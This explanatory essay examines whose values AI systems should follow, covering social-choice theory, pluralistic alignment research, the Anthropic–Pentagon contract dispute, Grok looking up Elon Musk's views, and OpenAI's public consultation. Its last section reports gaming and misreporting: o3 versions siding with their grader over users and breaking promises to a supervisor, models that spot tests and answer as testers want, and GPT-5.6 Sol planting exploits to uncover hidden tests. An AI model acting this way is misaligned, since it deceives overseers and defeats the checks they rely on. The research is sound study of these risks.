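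Larger groups usually agree on less. A company's AI can suit its workers, shareholders and suppliers while taking customers from a competitor, and most societies permit this. Two countries with military AI may agree on much less, and no government has authority over both to settle their disputes.

This proposal answers the claim that there is nothing to align to, but it needs institutions strong enough to constrain the operators. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist who ran an AI for society's benefit would become a dictator if he misjudged what people wanted or they changed their minds, a danger Hotz would also recognise. A democratic process can correct him only if he cannot overpower it, so social alignment itself depends on some balance of power.

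### Votes, weights and fallbacks

Aggregation is any rule that turns many people's differing preferences into one choice. Majority voting can produce a cycle with only three factions. If they rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Korinek and Balwit also cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1950 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. His theorem applies when there are three or more options and covers any rule that uses only people's rankings, respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options only by how people rank those two. No such rule can always produce a consistent order unless it makes one person a dictator.

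A rule can avoid this result by also considering how much each person gains. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual argument for adding up those gains, which comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the AI and all the people choose consistently under uncertainty and share the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, the AI does too. The AI must then maximise a weighted sum of people's benefits,

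U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is the benefit to person i and wᵢ is that person's weight. The theorem leaves the weights open. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because someone who did not know which person they would become should consider each equally likely.

Suppose an AI has to choose one of three policies for two groups. The table lists each policy's benefit to each group, then its score under two sets of weights and two versions of a bargaining rule.

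| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Bargaining, fallback (3, 3) | Bargaining, fallback (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 6 | **9.2** | ruled out | **8** |
| Y | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 4 | ruled out |
| Z | 7 | 6 | **6.5** | 6.9 | **12** | 6 |

With equal weights, Z wins with 6.5 points. X wins whenever group 1's weight is above 4/7, or about 0.57, and scores 9.2 at a weight of 0.9. The result also depends on the units. Measuring group 1's benefits on a scale with numbers twice as large would make X win even with equal weights, by 11 points to 10. A weighted sum therefore requires a way to compare one group's benefits with the other's.

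The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule that avoids this comparison. Each group has a fallback, which is what it gets if the groups don't agree, and any policy that leaves a group below its fallback is ruled out. Of the remaining policies, the selected policy is the one with the largest product of the two groups' gains over their fallbacks. If the fallback is (3, 3), X is ruled out because group 2 would get only 2. Y gives gains of 1 and 4, with a product of 4, while Z gives gains of 4 and 3, with a product of 12, so Z is selected.

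If group 1 owns the computers and would do well alone, the fallback becomes (6, 0). This rules out Y. Z gives gains of 1 and 6, and X gives gains of 4 and 2. X is chosen because the product of its gains is 8, compared with 6 for Z. Both groups are better off than without a deal, but group 2 gets only a third of what it would have had under Z.

All four calculations give the AI a definite target even though the groups disagree about which policy is best. But the result depends on the weights and the fallback, and a group that controls the AI can influence both. This gives Hotz a better argument for spreading power than the claim that no common values exist. People who could manage without a deal can insist on a fairer one, and this also applies to Leahy's handshake.

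A fallback that treats everyone equally can still be a bad one. Arbital discusses a bargaining proposal by Bostrom in which, if talks fail, each party has a random chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the others, the fallback is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1 percent could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with this objection and agreed that it was reason enough to reject the fallback.

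### Many standards or a shared floor

Developers already aggregate people's preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking.

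Zhi-Xuan and colleagues oppose making humanity's combined preferences the target of a single powerful AI. They argue that comparing benefits across people requires a moral justification that the mathematics does not provide, and that no computer could feasibly find the best policy for everyone. They also think no developer able to build an impartial AI would have an incentive to do so, because developers answer to investors and governments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a "tyranny of creator values" instead.

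One proposal is to build many AI systems, each following norms that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. Suppose most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their enjoyment might favour allowing this, but negotiated norms could let copyright holders veto it. People can more easily agree on how an assistant should behave than on the best future for the world. A few companies have consulted the public about such norms. But a company that can release its model without anyone's consent has a strong bargaining position, because it can go ahead even if negotiations fail.

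Three papers from 2026 disagree about how much common ground remains. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) comes closest to Hotz's view. A principal is a person or body whose instructions or interests an AI system is meant to serve. LaCroix argues that as the number of principals grows, the preferences they all share dwindle to practically none. They still share ideas such as justice and welfare, but these are too coarse to determine what a system should do. LaCroix calls the idea of completely aligning a sufficiently complex system with all its principals "incoherent", but does not apply the word to humanity.

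LaCroix gives the example of software that predicts crime from past arrests. Arrest records partly reflect where the police have been, so the software sends more officers to neighbourhoods that already had many, and the residents have little chance to correct it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was easier to align because it has a precise goal and few people have a direct stake in it. LaCroix concludes that institutions must keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. This is a good argument against trying to satisfy every preference of every person, but it does not rule out Korinek and Balwit's partial ranking, which needs only general agreement, or a bargain, which needs no shared preferences.

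Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree that there is no single humanity to align with, but they do not want AI to reflect whatever people value. In one survey they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. An AI that followed local opinion might help people pay bribes. Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no group's preferences can override: the AI should try to solve the user's problem competently while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, it should adapt to different customs and to legitimate disagreements, such as how much weight to give the individual or the family.

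Critics might call this floor a Western preference. Kazeev and Phan reply that one can check each part without asking what a population prefers, for example by comparing a model's statements with the facts or with its own probability estimates. That makes the floor easier to test, but it does not show that everyone would put honesty first. The floor also leaves most conflicts of interest unsettled, since an honest, accurate and lawful AI could carry out either X or Z in the example above. Lawfulness gives little protection if the AI's controller also writes the laws, and they concede that a developer whose government requires false statements must either obey or leave the market.

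Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values do not provide a unique or fixed target, because they differ between people, conflict and change over time. AI may also change them. For example, people who became used to AI systems acting on their own might approve of behaviour they would once have rejected. Großmann considers a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI with principles that a fair process produces. He finds it more plausible than a search for the one correct set of values, but says people would still have to agree on what makes a process fair.

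Alignment can have a target even if no target is uniquely correct. A country could adopt any of many different constitutions, and its citizens can still tell whether the government obeys the one they have. Großmann's point about changing values is harder to answer, because a company could make its AI look better aligned by changing what people want.

### Agreement about the worst outcomes

People who disagree about the best outcome may still agree about the worst. One reader replied to Miller that alignment only has to rule out horrible results such as extinction and does not require a perfect set of human values. Another wrote that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death. Korinek and Balwit count avoiding human extinction among the few goals that almost everyone shares. In the example with two groups, extinction would be a fourth policy worth (0, 0). No choice of weights would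 select it, and both versions of the bargaining rule would exclude it.

Miller answered that some people do advocate extinction, including certain environmental extremists and anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring new people into existence. Their dissent defeats a rule that requires unanimity, but not one that requires near-universal agreement. Their views matter more under Hotz's plan, as Leahy pointed out. Miller also worried that focusing on what everybody shares would distract researchers from conflicts between families, companies, nations and religions, which AI could make worse.

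The agreement about extinction refutes the strong claim that humanity has nothing in common for an AI to follow. It also gives almost everyone a reason to want researchers to learn how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one. But it does not settle how much freedom or progress people should give up to lower the risk, which Hotz and Leahy disagreed about. People also don't all have the same reason to prevent a tyranny, since the person in charge may prefer it to every alternative.

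## Whose wishes AI systems followed in 2025 and 2026

Even when almost everyone agrees on something, an AI will act on that agreement only if the people who build and run it make it do so. Hotz predicted that an AI would serve whoever controls it. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show whose wishes prevailed when people wanted different things from the same system. A fourth, an experiment on a model that OpenAI owned, tests whether even a developer can be sure of controlling its own model.

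### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted exceptions for "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons", according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).

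Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to include the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

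Anthropic argued that fully autonomous weapons lack the judgement of trained troops and need guardrails that do not exist yet. It said it had offered to help make them more reliable. In another statement, Anthropic accepted that decisions about military operations belong to the military, and said its exceptions concerned only broad kinds of use. The Pentagon did not want to depend on a company that sets its own limits on what the military may do. According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Hegseth's central point was that such restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

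The department's objection has some merit, because voters can remove a government whose military policy they dislike but cannot remove Anthropic's executives. However, "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the government helps to write and interpret the law. The Americans whom the military might have watched had no part in the negotiations.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered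 by a 2018 law on government purchasing.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The latest ruling, which favours the department, may therefore not be final.

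The dispute supports Hotz's view that people will fight over whom an AI answers to. It also shows that "whoever controls it" can mean several parties at once. Anthropic trained Claude and wrote the terms of use, the department's staff and contractors gave it work, and the government had legal power over all of them. Anthropic could refuse to drop the exceptions, and had not dropped them, but it could not stop the department from removing Claude.

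Having several AI companies to choose from helps the department, which can buy from one that accepts its terms, but it doesn't help the people under surveillance. Hotz's remedy would have to give those people power too, and a private AI at home would be a weak defence against a military that is watching them.

Anthropic's two exceptions also reflect different sides of the 2023 debate. It objected to autonomous weapons partly because they were unreliable, which is close to Leahy's worry about control. Better control would not remove the objection to mass surveillance, because a model that carried out surveillance exactly as instructed would be more dangerous to the people being watched.

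### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI released the model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting this first. In one answer about Israel and Palestine, 54 of Grok's 64 citations referred to Musk's views. The technology site TechCrunch then found the same behaviour on several other topics.

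Users could see this because Grok displayed its searches and its written reasoning. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, was among several people who reproduced it. When asked to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict, Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The technology site The Decoder reports similar searches for questions about abortion and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line from the reasoning: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

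The behaviour surprised some experts, according to an Associated Press story carried by The Journal, *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Willison (2025) told the agency that he found the model impressive, but that people who buy software do not want surprises like this.

xAI gave its own explanation by 15 July, as reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). When a user asked what Grok "thinks", the model inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk, and so it went looking for Musk's position. The company accepted that some of the model's answers had been unwanted. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation.

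If xAI's account is right, nobody told Grok to defer to Musk, and the model inferred whose opinion should count from the fact that xAI made it. The pattern of searches fits this account, since a company doesn't need its chatbot to agree with its owner about the best mango. But the pattern would look the same if xAI had deliberately trained the model to defer to Musk on political questions.

Either way, people who asked for Grok's opinion were likely to get its owner's, and they had to wait for xAI to change this. This supports Hotz on the political question. It is a less clear example of a machine obeying its owner because, according to xAI, the company had not asked for this behavior.

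Outsiders caught the behaviour only because Grok ran a visible search. If a company trained its owner's opinions into a model, there would be no search for users to find. Hotz's remedy would only partly help, because people who run a model on their own computer can rewrite its system prompt but would find it much harder to remove opinions the model picked up in training.

### OpenAI's public consultation

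OpenAI has invited outsiders to influence how its models behave. It sets out the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec, which includes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users can change defaults such as the tone of an answer, but neither they nor developers can override the hard rules.

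For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about how an AI should behave. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices.

OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with those of the participants, who did not have to read the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

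The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledged that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the written rules.

OpenAI drafted changes from the results, then adopted some, postponed others and set others aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the consultation, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The adopted change clarified that a model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party. The October 2025 version of the rules includes this wording and gives a persuasive speech for an election candidate as an example of what a model may write. It still forbids a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to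 turn him against the mayor.

Many participants had wanted to allow more political content tailored to particular people, and a large share had supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither proposal. It said it was still exploring how to permit erotica in age-appropriate settings, and it considered tailored political messages too risky because people could use them for large-scale manipulation. Participants had judged one answer at a time, without being asked to weigh such effects on society. These effects are externalities in Korinek and Balwit's sense, so OpenAI may have served social alignment better by overruling its participants.

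But OpenAI made this judgement itself. Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version. OpenAI did not check with the participants that its proposals matched what they had meant. It was also less willing to accept changes to rules higher in the chain of command, which users cannot override.

OpenAI also does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, and wants the models to follow the chain of command even where some people would dislike the result. Hotz might accept its reason, which is that OpenAI would become the judge of a vast range of moral questions if its models obeyed only the instructions it considered good for society.

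In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what the participants disagreed about. They published around 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts, many of which participants had written. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary, while another was to include relevant Islamic context. For many prompts, no single answer could reasonably have satisfied every criterion.

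The researchers therefore also made a short list of up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. They tested the lists on 982 people, some of whom had not taken part before. The lists put a pair of answers in the same order as everyone's combined rankings 76 percent of the time. The lists predicted one person's choice between two answers only a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

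A rule for combining people's preferences produced a usable target even on subjects chosen for being contentious, although many individuals would have preferred a different answer. This counts against the strong claim that people who disagree give an AI nothing to follow. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among the people surveyed. The consultation supports Hotz on the question of control, because participants could advise OpenAI but not overrule it.

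### A model that followed its grader

OpenAI's final say over the Model Spec matters only if its models do what the company wants. Leahy had put this problem ahead of the question of ownership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety lab Apollo Research, tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model do what the company wants.

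In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both models act the same way, so nobody can tell them apart from their behaviour.

The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In the documents for one copy, the grader preferred a certain style of code and users preferred the alternative. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. If R is how often a copy uses the style, the measure is

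gap = R(grader wants the style, users don't) − R(users want the style, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The two parties' preferences have to conflict because a model that had learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it for their sake. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

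To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. They then tested versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

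In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table gives the share of trials in which each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
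|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had already broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before the researchers gave it any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task done did not make it dishonest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it almost completely honest, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Someone who saw only the 9 percent figure might have concluded that the model valued its promises.

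These results come from intermediate versions without safety training. They also cover only coding, where Højmark and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest. Other training can increase the effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests for a higher score shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The tendency may also become harder to measure, because some models identify such conflicts as tests and give the answer they predict the testers want.

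OpenAI had developed o3 and was running it on computers it controlled, which is roughly the situation in which Hotz had said an AI is aligned with its owner. He could reply that OpenAI also built the grader, so the model was still following something that belonged to the company. OpenAI could then steer the model by changing what the grader rewards. But this would work only as long as the grader's scores matched what the company wanted and the model believed a grader was scoring it.

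Models can also exploit the scoring. Højmark and colleagues give the example of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, tested the model before release and found that it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.
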